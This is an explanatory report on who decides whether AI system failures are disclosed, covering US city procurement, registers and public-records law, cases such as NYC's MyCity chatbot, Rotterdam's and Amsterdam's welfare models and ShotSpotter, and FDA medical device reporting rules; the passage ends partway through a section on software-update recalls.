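# Who decides whether an AI failure is disclosed, compared across sectors and legal regimes

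## How the decision to disclose an AI failure is made

An AI failure occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives a wrong, harmful or unauthorised result, in use or in testing, whether or not anyone is harmed. Such a system usually involves two organisations. The developer (called the "manufacturer" in device law and the "vendor" in city purchasing contracts) builds the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital, police force or army, uses it. Sometimes one company is both. After a failure, one or the other normally has some freedom to decide whether to report it, to whom, when and in how much detail. This freedom, called disclosure discretion, is much wider in some sectors than in others.

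*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions of failure in use and found that most official ones, including the European Union's, are based on harm that has actually happened. Others also include near misses. Anyone who counts only actual harm will miss failures that a tester or an alert nurse caught in time, which may be just as instructive.

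### One failure from four positions

In July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a bank fraud warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, after facial recognition software linked her to the case. She says she has never visited Fargo. She spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges.

Lipps says she knew from the first day that the police had the wrong woman, but a person can't learn from the arrest itself which software produced her name.

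The deployer's knowledge was split between two police departments. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, had run photographs from the suspects' fake identity cards through their own software and passed the result to Fargo. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs. West Fargo police knew which pictures they had used and that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, learned about the mix-up in March 2026, almost three months after Lipps went home and a week after his department had maintained that it used the right safeguards.

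The Jerusalem Post names the developer as Clearview AI. A developer knows how its software ranks faces, and it could find out whether similar matches had misled other police forces if those forces told it.

Press accounts of the Lipps case don't mention a regulator, so the fourth position, the regulator's, needs another example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices, including TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the agency had unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the maker added a machine-learning algorithm, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. A regulator can see a pattern across hospitals that no single surgeon sees, but it can't tell from unconfirmed reports alone whether the algorithm caused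 any of these events.

### The five steps to a public record

A failure becomes a public record only if someone notices it, traces it to the AI, judges that it meets a reporting trigger (a condition that makes a report compulsory, such as a death or a crash), sends the report, and publishes it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar filtering process for public databases of AI incidents and notes that the biases at successive stages multiply.

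Noticing a failure is mostly up to the deployer and the developer, who hold the logs and employ the people who watch them, and they miss many failures. Some of the best figures cover hospital care in general, with or without AI. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a review by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that hospitals failed to capture half of these events, often because they defined harm narrowly. Automatic monitoring also has gaps. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) found that humans, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Users often had to report invalid answers themselves.

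The deployer also has the most control over tracing, since it knows where it uses AI and the people affected may not. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old whose doctors asked Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, three times to cover an injection. Magnuson learned that AI had made the decision only at the third refusal. Tracing can be hard even when the facts are known. In the Lipps case, it is unclear whether the software made an error. Zibolski said that the photo on a fake card might not show the person using it, so the match may have been reasonable and the detectives may have misinterpreted it.

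A legislature, a regulator or a contract sets the trigger, but the organisation that would have to report generally decides whether its own case meets it. A trigger such as "a likely risk to people" leaves much more room for argument than a death does. The same organisation also controls the fourth step, sending the report, and may not send it even when required to. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* followed 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state rules required a report for 15 of them, and the hospitals reported 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. If hospitals record half of all harm events and report 12 of every 94 they record, about 6 in 100 harm events are reported outside the hospital. This is a rough estimate from a small sample.

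A regulator, a court or, for military systems, a classification officer often decides whether a failure is made public. A report may go to an authority without being published, which makes it a regulator-only report. In the Lipps case, the public learned of the software from court documents obtained by the television station WDAY, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

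An AI failure can be disclosed to the affected person, a regulator, other deployers of the same system or the public, and the choice of audience matters as much as the choice to disclose. The affected person needs to know in order to contest a decision or claim compensation. A regulator can order a fix. Other deployers need an early warning, with technical detail that would mean little to the public. Telling one audience doesn't ensure that the others find out. A hospital can be frank with a patient and tell nobody else, and a manufacturer can file a report that the patient never hears about. Warnings between users often need their own channel, such as the reporting network that ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026).

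### What the steps do to the numbers

The five steps combine into a simple formula:

published reports = failures × share noticed × share traced to the AI × share that meets the trigger × share reported × share published

Each share counts only the failures that got through the step before. Here is an invented example with two systems.

| Step | System A: share | Failures left | System B: share | Failures left |
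|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | | 1,000 | | 400 |
| Noticed | 0.5 | 500 | 0.8 | 320 |
| Traced to the AI | 0.4 | 200 | 0.8 | 256 |
| Meets the trigger | 0.3 | 60 | 0.3 | about 77 |
| Reported | 0.6 | 36 | 0.9 | about 69 |
| Published | 0.5 | 18 | 1.0 | about 69 |

System B fails less than half as often as the other system but looks almost four times worse in the published counts. The trigger is the same for both, and the gap comes from closer monitoring, more faithful reporting and full publication of System B's failures. A reader who has only the published counts would penalize System B for these practices.

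In principle, one can also use the formula to estimate the number of failures from the number of reports. Dividing System A's 18 reports by the product of its shares, 0.018, gives the original 1,000 failures. Public health agencies do something similar for food poisoning. *About FoodNet*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes a "burden of illness pyramid" in which some people fall ill, some of those see a doctor, some of those give a sample, and so on up to the official report. The agency surveys laboratories, doctors and the population to measure each step, then uses the results to estimate how many people fell ill. There is no comparably developed method for AI. Mengesha and colleagues found no agreed way of analysing AI incident data over time.

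Comparing a system's reports from one year to the next can show whether its failures are increasing, if the share of failures that gets reported stays the same. Twice as many reports would then mean twice as many failures, but in practice that share changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a developer that improves its monitoring may seem to be getting worse.

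### Five tests of usable failure data

For a set of records to teach anyone how AI systems fail, it has to pass five tests.

The criteria for when an AI failure must be disclosed have to be fixed, because if organisations choose what to report, the number of reports measures their willingness to report. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) write in *From Incidents to Insights* that data like those in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news stories, typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

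An event-level record is necessary, meaning a published entry about one failure rather than a yearly total. Nobody can check a total for duplicates or patterns. Even databases with separate entries have trouble with duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues note that the incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, groups news articles within four-day windows, so an event that stays in the news for longer can appear as several.

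The record has to identify the AI. An entry that attributed the Lipps arrest to mistaken identity would be accurate, but researchers looking for facial recognition failures would not find it.

A disclosure also has to describe the cause, because the remedy depends on it. A software error calls for a change to the software, while a detective's misreading of a match calls for the kind of training and tighter rules that Zibolski announced. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that working out a cause requires activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it could use, none of which appear in databases built from news articles. Developers and deployers may well have this information, but outsiders cannot analyse it unless the company releases it.

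Finally, comparing systems requires an exposure figure, which measures how much people used each system, in miles, scans or queries. Suppose System A failed 1,000 times in 10 million queries and System B failed 400 times in 1 million. A failed once in 10,000 queries and B once in 2,500, so B is worse per use, though the published reports gave no good reason to think so. Real counts often lack this figure. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen known wrongful arrests linked to the technology, but without the number of police searches, readers can't tell whether the rate is high or very low.

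Mengesha and colleagues show how much a conclusion can change when exposure, here the number of conversations, is taken into account. They estimated that when US users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, it encouraged the idea, or failed to discourage it, about 2.4 million times in 2024 and 4 million times in 2025. Such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million over the same period, so the share in which the chatbot responded this way fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for the first year and twelve for the second. Judging by those entries alone, chatbots would have seemed to be becoming far more dangerous per conversation. I would not rely on the exact estimates, because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot on the market.

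### Reasons to disclose and to withhold

Disclosing an AI failure can warn others who use the same system, give injured people a way to seek redress, and let developers and regulators learn from others' mistakes. Most of these benefits go to outsiders, while whoever discloses the failure bears the disadvantages.

Liability is an obvious risk of disclosure, because anything a city admits during litigation may be used against it in court. At the press conference where Zibolski admitted errors, Fargo's mayor said that the matter was under litigation and that the city had contacted its insurer. Zibolski apologised for the effect on public trust but, citing the open investigation, did not apologise to Lipps. Lipps sued the city and a detective that September (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). By early December the city had asked the court to dismiss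 the $10 million suit (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

Other reasons against disclosure have more to do with what a good report contains. A precise account of a failure can expose trade secrets, identify the people involved and, while the flaw remains open, show attackers how to cause the failure again. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of incident reporting for AI agents, recommends that standardised reports protect privacy by avoiding narrative text and using fairly coarse categories. That is sensible, but it makes the test of a described cause harder to meet, because the cause is often given in the narrative.

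The risk of losing business also affects the decision to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a firm that can pay to learn the expected harm from its product. Buyers pay less for a riskier product, so the firm's profit falls as expected harm rises. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm discloses good results and withholds bad ones. Silence makes buyers suspicious, but only up to a point, because they cannot tell whether the firm hid a bad result or never tested.

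If disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests must publish whatever it finds. Testing is then worth only E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]), the average profit when buyers know the harm minus the profit when they assume the average harm. This is less than testing is worth when the firm can withhold the results, so fewer firms test. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can leave society better off. The difference between the rules disappears under strict liability, where the firm always compensates the injured and buyers no longer need to care about the risk.

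A duty to report can raise the fourth share, the failures a company reports, but lower the first, the failures it notices. Suppose, in the invented example, that a new law raises System A's reporting share from 0.6 to 0.9, and the company responds by cutting back its monitoring, so that it notices 0.3 of its failures instead of 0.5. Published reports fall from 18 to about 16. How far this happens with AI is an open question. The model covers knowledge that a company spends money to acquire, but a company may learn of some AI failures without monitoring because they hurt someone. The concern therefore applies most to failures that it would find only by monitoring.

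Fear of blame affects individuals in much the same way, and there is some evidence that rules can help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better where the people reporting share an interest in the problem, or where legal safe harbours protect those who come forward. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites European aviation, which has both compulsory and voluntary reporting, requires authorities to remove identifying details, and shields people from punishment for honest mistakes under a "just culture" policy.

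## City governments' contracts, registers and public records

In the United States, no general law requires a city to disclose that one of its AI systems has failed. The city mostly decides for itself, through its contracts, the lists of systems it publishes and its instructions to staff. Outsiders can use public-records law to request whatever the city has written down and kept.

### What a city can ask of a vendor

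A city can't report a failure that its vendor has kept from it, and vendors can be reluctant to share information. In 2023, companies hesitated to answer when San José, California, asked how their products handled privacy and data. The city's staff found that other governments had the same trouble, and that November about 50 agencies held the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, describe a would-be supplier of translation software that called its accuracy figure proprietary, although the agency needed it to compare bids. They argue that cities gain leverage by asking for the same things together, because companies don't want to build a different product for each city. Doty works for San José and so isn't a neutral source,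 but the economic argument seems right.

In March 2024, the GovAI Coalition released a set of templates that includes the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, a form that vendors complete while bidding. The form covers how the developer trained and tested the system, how well it performs, what biases it has and what kinds of errors it can make, but it has no question about past failures. A vendor whose software had contributed to a wrongful arrest in one city could answer every question truthfully when bidding in another without mentioning the arrest.

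Vendors also skip much of what the form does ask for. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is based on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 vendors and officials. Twenty-one of the FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test data. Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for.

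The coalition puts completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. Some vendors told the researchers that they wanted the exposure, but publicity also makes vendors cautious. "Everything's FOIAed", one said, meaning that a competitor could get the answers through a freedom-of-information request. Other vendors didn't know the answers because they had built their product on another company's model and couldn't see inside it.

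The vendor agreement has more force because a city attaches it to the contract. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes ten legally binding provisions, with requirements on performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. Each agency's lawyers adapt the text, so the duty to report an incident may differ from city to city. Because the contract creates duties between the vendor and the city, the vendor can meet its duty by telling the city, and residents learn of an incident only if the city discloses it.

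Terms like these seem to be rare in practice. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77%, transparency provisions, which include audit rights and reporting obligations, 5.3%, and fairness and accountability provisions 2.4%. These are state, not city, contracts, and the share of provisions is an imperfect measure because one well-written clause may be all a contract needs. Still, an omission can last a long time, since contracts in another collection of state contracts lasted seven years on average.

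From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. According to Kim and Kesari, the contract had no meaningful provision for independent performance audits, which might have exposed the system's 93% false-positive rate much earlier.

A contract clause also doesn't cover software that a city acquires outside its conventional purchasing process. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), based on interviews with 18 employees of seven US cities, found that cities often acquire AI this way. Kim and Kesari give the example of a city renewing an older technology contract for a product that now has AI features.

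Larger buyers can ask for more. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025) require a contractor to measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of its training data and to share the results with the state on request. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, has proposed a clause that would make contractors report incidents within 72 hours, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). The Coalition for Government Procurement's *CGP GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) object to the GSA's terms on the grounds that most contractors use or integrate someone else's language model and can answer only for what they control. A small city that makes the same demand will hear the same objection, and it has far less money to spend.

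### Who hears about an incident

The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, the coalition's template for handling failures, defines an incident broadly as "an alleged harm or near harm event". Even a minor expense or inconvenience is enough. Under the plan, staff who assess an allegation should lean towards finding harm when there is a plausible argument for it.

The definition of near harm is much narrower. Something other than the AI must have prevented the harm, and whatever prevented it "should not have been put in place specifically to prevent the harm". This excludes failures that safeguards catch. For example, if a facial recognition system proposes the wrong person and an officer whose job is to check matches rejects the result, the event isn't a near harm. A city may want this rule because a translation tool with a human reviewer might otherwise generate incidents every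 day.

The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* (2024) lets the city's privacy officer decide whether an event is serious enough for a formal response. The plan then sorts incidents into three risk levels. News of a low-risk incident goes to the chief information officer, the privacy officer, the security chief and, where there is one, the department's AI representative. News of a medium-risk incident also goes to the department head. A high-risk incident, such as one with clear evidence of harm to someone's civil rights, health care or job, brings in the city manager's office, public relations and elected officials.

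The plan sets no deadline in hours or days for any of these notices. A comparable state document, the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, has a notification step "Within 24-48 Hours". The City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024) does set a deadline for the first report. Staff who learn that an AI has caused harm must tell their supervisor, the privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations "no later than 24 hours after discovery". Breaking the policy can lead to dismissal. The 24-hour rule applies only where the AI "has caused harm", so an employee who sees a near miss should report it under the plan but has no deadline.

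All three recipients are inside city government. Under the plan, the response team "will use its discretion to publicly release information" in line with existing policy. The plan advises caution about release, particularly of vulnerabilities attackers could exploit. It also calls for the city's lawyers to join as early as possible to work out questions of legal privilege and liability.

The plan lists unjustified imprisonment as a harm to civil liberties, so if an arrest like Angela Lipps's happened in San José, it would count as an incident, probably at the highest level, and elected officials would hear of it. But the plan would not require the city to publish an account or to tell the person in jail that software had produced her name.

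It is unclear how many governments follow such a plan. Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* reports that the coalition had more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies by April 2026, when San José's council voted to turn it into an independent nonprofit. Agencies can belong to the coalition without using its templates, however. Kuehnert and colleagues put the number of public bodies that use the FactSheet at over 300. Slides from a coalition meeting, on the City of San José's website, mark as complete a goal of 100 agencies adopting "some part of our templates", which an agency could do without using the incident plan.

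Vendors have been slower to take part. The coalition hoped to have 200 FactSheets in its registry by March 2025 but counted "50+" that August (GovAI Coalition, 2025). The new nonprofit also plans to raise money from private sponsors, which could become awkward because its purpose is to make demands of vendors. For now, vendors can't sit on its procurement committee.

### Registers and yearly tool lists

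An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses. San José has kept one since January 2023, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2024). Under the City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024), the city adds each approved system to the list and publishes the vendor's FactSheet, along with a form in which the department describes the system's likely effects on residents. Departments using riskier systems may also have to submit a one- or two-page annual report with a project summary, performance measures and future plans.

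None of these documents has a place to record failures. A year with many failures could show up as a lower accuracy figure in the performance measures, but a reader would not learn what went wrong or who was affected.

New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires each agency to report annually on the algorithmic tools it used in the previous calendar year, including each tool's purpose, the kind of data it uses and any vendor's role. The law doesn't require agencies to report what the tools got wrong. The Dutch national algorithm register, which opened in December 2022, has more detailed entries, with fields for legal basis, human involvement and risk management, but it has no field for incidents either.

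Registers have gaps in coverage too. The *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* answers 22 standard questions about each system it lists, but it leaves out tools used only for internal administration or cybersecurity. The city calls the first release preliminary.

Cities' voluntary disclosures tend to be good news, much as Polinsky and Shavell's disclosure model would predict. The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025), released in September, reported that cameras mounted on city vehicles had achieved 97% accuracy for potholes and 88% for rubbish and debris. Macasero's article the following April gave only the 97% figure, for a system that finds potholes, parking violations and illegal dumping.

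A register is more useful as an index, because a resident or reporter who knows that a system exists, what the city calls it and who sold it can write a precise request for the city's other records on it.

### Public-records requests and trade secrets

Every US state has a law that lets people request government records, and the Netherlands has a national one. The agency that holds the records makes the first decision on what to release. A requester who disagrees can usually appeal and then go to court, which takes time and often money. The laws cover only records that exist, so a request can't uncover a failure that nobody wrote down. An incident file like San José's should in principle be open to a request. Privileged legal advice generally isn't, however, and the early involvement of lawyers may make part of the file privileged.

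The public records exemption that matters most for AI protects trade secrets. New York State's public records law, which also covers the city, allows an agency to withhold commercial information if its release would cause "substantial injury" to a company's competitive position. A vendor can reasonably argue that its source code qualifies. The argument is weaker for an error rate, because a competitor can't use it to build anything. But an official with little technical knowledge may accept the vendor's view to avoid a dispute.

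Some agencies have used the trade secret exemption to withhold their own decision rules. Kim and Kesari describe an Idaho agency that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits because, it said, the formula was a vendor's trade secret. Other agencies lack the information to release. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic information about their own algorithms, such as the data behind them.

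San José tells bidders in advance what it may have to release under public records law. That is fair to vendors, but it may also lead them to leave useful detail out of their documents, as the interviews about FactSheets suggest.

### Four failures and how they came out

In October 2023 New York City launched an AI chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters at The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, tested it with questions whose answers they could check against the law. Colin Lecher's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reports that the chatbot told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash, all of which is illegal in New York.

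Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online as a pilot, with stronger warnings to users. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said that it was unusable and that he would end it to save money.

The reporters needed no documents or cooperation, because anyone could type a question into the chatbot. Few city systems are this open to the public. For example, a welfare recipient whom an algorithm selects for a fraud investigation sees only the investigator, not the algorithm.

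Until 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested records about such systems from governments across Europe. Rotterdam disclosed more than the others, handing over the code and eventually the model itself. In *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED described running the model on realistic profiles and changing details to see how the score changed. The model used 315 variables, and being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could all raise a person's ranking.

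Rotterdam had already stopped using the model by then, after its audit office warned of possible bias, so the request came too late to spare anyone an investigation. The request did let outsiders see how the model treated people, which a summary from the city would not have done. An agency that regarded its formula as the vendor's property, as Idaho's did, would have had a ready reason to refuse.

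Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city consulted experts and welfare recipients, left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality, and tested for bias. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often, so the developers reweighted the training data. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications, then dropped it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), in that trial the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating.

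Amsterdam then voluntarily let the reporters examine the model's successive versions and the results of the pilot. This is the most instructive of the four cases because the record covers both the failure and the attempted repair, a correction that worked on old data but not on new applicants. It may also be the hardest to repeat. Amsterdam had acted carefully and stopped in time, so disclosure reflected fairly well on it, whereas a city that had carelessly harmed people would have had much less reason to open its files.

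The fourth failure came out through an official with a legal right to inspect another department's records. ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police. In June 2024 the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published an audit of the police department's ShotSpotter contract. The auditors compared alerts from a sample of months in 2022 and 2023 with what officers had recorded on arrival. Officers confirmed shootings for 8% to 20% of alerts, depending on the month. In June 2023 they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts (13%), classed 771 (82%) as unfounded and could not settle the other 47.

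The company was largely meeting the contract's accuracy target of 90%. It could do so even if most alerts led to nothing, because the target measured only how much real gunfire the system caught. Suppose 100 shootings take place, and the system detects 90 of them but also sends 600 false alerts. It has caught 90% of the shootings, but only 90 of its 690 alerts, or 13%, are real. If a city's contract measures only the share of shootings detected, the city can receive satisfactory reports for years while officers spend most of their callouts searching for shootings they never confirm.

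The company's defenders point out that a gunshot can leave neither a casing nor a witness, so an alert that officers call unfounded is not always a false alarm. The true share of correct alerts is probably above 13%, though nobody knows by how much. The police department disputed the audit's findings and renewed the contract that December.

### Whether cities should keep the choice

The best argument for leaving the decision to cities is that they have few staff to spare. San José, which leads the coalition, faced a $56 million deficit and a hiring freeze in 2026, and Kim and Kesari note that its privacy office has no budget line of its own. A small town may have only one technology officer. A duty to investigate and publish every wrong answer from a chatbot could take up that officer's week, or lead the town to stop looking for wrong answers.

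A second difficulty is that a town that insists on publishing failures may lose bidders or get vaguer answers from vendors. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor was forthcoming because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that the questions were not a trap. Publicity could also discourage officials from using pilots to find out whether something works. If every failed trial becomes a headline, they may stop running trials or keep failing ones going. Amsterdam's openness about Smart Check won the city some respect, but it also made that failure far better known than failures that other cities publicized less.

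The people harmed when a failure is kept quiet have no part in the decision to disclose it. A shopkeeper who follows illegal advice from a city chatbot can face a fine, and a family that the police or the welfare office wrongly suspects may never learn why. Nondisclosure also hurts other governments. In the national collection of state contracts that Kim and Kesari use, more than four in five came through a single cooperative purchasing programme, in which one state negotiates terms that others adopt. Because so many governments buy on the same terms, and often from the same vendors, a failure in one city is quite likely to recur in another.

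Having a small staff is a better reason to write a short report than to write none. The worry about pilots is about publicity, and doesn't justify keeping a failure from other cities that are about to buy the same product. The coalition's registry was designed to let agencies share their experience of vendors, and Kuehnert and colleagues recommend more of this exchange. The public could still request records of these exchanges, so officials might be guarded in them. But a purchasing officer needs only a few lines to warn counterparts in other cities, and the warning could reach them before they sign a contract.

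### How city records do on the five tests

The table sets the main kinds of city record against the tests for usable failure data.

| Record | Fixed trigger | Event-level record | AI identified | Cause described | Exposure known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San José's incident files | Partly | Kept, but not routinely published | Yes | Internally | Not required |
| Registers and yearly lists | For listing a system, not for a failure | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
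| MyCity reporting | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rotterdam's disclosed model | No | No | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Smart Check pilot | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| ShotSpotter audit | No | No, monthly totals | Yes | No | Yes |

City records are most useful for identifying the AI involved, which hospital and police files often don't do. A register lists each system before any failure, and reporters and auditors who investigate a particular product also name it.

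City contracts, registers and public records are weakest at providing a fixed trigger for disclosure. Reporters chose to test MyCity, a comptroller chose to audit ShotSpotter, and Amsterdam chose to open its files. Nobody can work out from these cases how often city systems fail, or whether New York's fail more often than Houston's. Which cases reach the public depends heavily on where investigative reporters and active auditors work, and incident databases built from press reports have the same bias.

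San José's incident files could provide much better information, since the plan requires staff to document every incident and look for its root cause. The city's annual usage reports already give performance measures for some systems. If each report also gave the number of times the department had used the system and a line on each incident, with its cause, the city would have a published failure record. This would add perhaps a page to each report.

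## Who reports a medical device failure and who decides on a recall

Unlike city AI contracts, US medical device law has a fixed reporting trigger, deadlines and a public database of individual reports. A company that ignores the rules risks seizure of its products, fines and criminal prosecution. But the manufacturer still makes most of the judgements that lead to a report and usually decides whether to begin a recall.

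The rules are in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 803 covers reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and Part 806 covers repairs and removals. Part 7 covers voluntary recalls, and Part 810 covers recalls that the FDA orders.

### Who has to report

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* set out separate duties for manufacturers and hospitals.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
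|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
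| Hospital | Malfunctions | No duty | None |

The hospital's duties also apply to nursing homes and to outpatient surgery, diagnostic and treatment centres, but not to a "physician's office". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) includes dentists' offices in that term. A dentist who uses AI to read X-rays therefore has no duty to report even a serious failure.

Individual doctors and patients can report to the FDA voluntarily, but surveys suggest that many health professionals don't report the adverse events they see. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled studies of device safety reporting and found that about 45% of health professionals had encountered an adverse event involving a device, and about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, so these averages are rough.

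The manufacturer's 30 days to report begin when any employee learns of a reportable event, even a sales representative who hears about it from a customer. The current rule, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*, then requires the company to investigate and evaluate the cause.

### One missed tumour

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to help read chest scans. The software marks nothing on a patient's scan, and the radiologist sees nothing either. A year later, a second scan shows a lung tumour, and the radiologist can now see a faint trace of it on the first.

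Faint tumours are easy to miss, so the radiologist may attribute the miss to human error and never check what the software had marked. The hospital would then record an ordinary missed diagnosis, with no mention of AI.

If the hospital does connect the miss to the software, its duty to report depends on how badly the patient was harmed. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or requires treatment to prevent permanent damage. If the tumour has barely grown and the same operation can still remove it, the hospital can reasonably decide that there was no serious injury. It then doesn't have to tell anyone, because hospitals don't have to report malfunctions. If the cancer has spread, the hospital probably has to tell the manufacturer, and the FDA as well if the patient dies.

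The definition of "caused or contributed to" covers any device that "may have been a factor" in the harm, and it includes user error. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) adds that the failure of a diagnostic device counts even if it contributes to the harm only indirectly. The software could therefore meet this definition even though the patient died of cancer and a radiologist also read the scan. A hospital that blamed the radiologist alone would be reading the rule too narrowly, but an outsider would be unlikely to find out.

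The manufacturer then makes its own judgement, which may differ from the hospital's. The manufacturer doesn't have to report if someone qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that the device played no part. Under FDA guidance, physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers qualify, and they can be the company's own employees. The company must keep their reasoning on file, where FDA inspectors can read it.

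If the patient came to no serious harm, the manufacturer has to report the incident only if the device malfunctioned, meaning that it failed to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. That definition works better for an infusion pump that stops than for software that is expected to be wrong some of the time. Software labelled as finding 90% of tumours will miss about 10 in every 100 when it works as described, so a single miss can't show that it is performing worse than that. The manufacturer would need to know the miss rate across many hospitals, and hospitals have no duty to report most misses.

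A serious injury is reportable even when the device worked properly. So when a diagnostic AI misses a tumour, whether the miss leads to a report may depend on how fast the tumour grew.

A manufacturer that accepts its software malfunctioned must then judge whether the malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred. Under the guidance, companies should assume that it will recur, so they need to consider only the harm. A malfunction is reportable if the chance of death or serious injury is "not remote", and it is hard to deny that a missed lung tumour meets this test. Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the company generally has to report further cases for at least two years.

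The radiologist might instead have spotted the tumour that the software missed. Under the guidance, a manufacturer must still report a malfunction that a clinician catches in time if it would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. This rule is broader than San José's definition of near harm, which excludes failures that a safeguard catches. But the hospital doesn't have to tell the manufacturer, so the manufacturer may never find out.

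After a report gets through all these stages, the FDA removes trade secrets, the patient's identity and the hospital's name, then publishes the report in MAUDE, its database of device reports. Submitting a report isn't an admission that the device was at fault. Patients can ask the FDA for the information a report contains about them, but Part 803 doesn't require anyone to tell them the report exists.

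### When a software update is a recall

The manufacturer may respond to the missed tumour by retraining its software and sending the new version to every hospital that uses it. Part 806 requires a manufacturer to report, within 10 working days, any correction or removal it makes to reduce a risk to health. A correction can be an adjustment that leaves the device where it is, so a software update can qualify. The FDA created the reporting duty in *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* (1997), under a 1990 act of Congress.

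The definitions in Part 806 of the eCFR exempt changes from reporting if they improve a device's performance without reducing a risk to health. An update that "improves detection of small nodules" could be exempt, or it could reduce a risk to health, and the company is the first to decide which.

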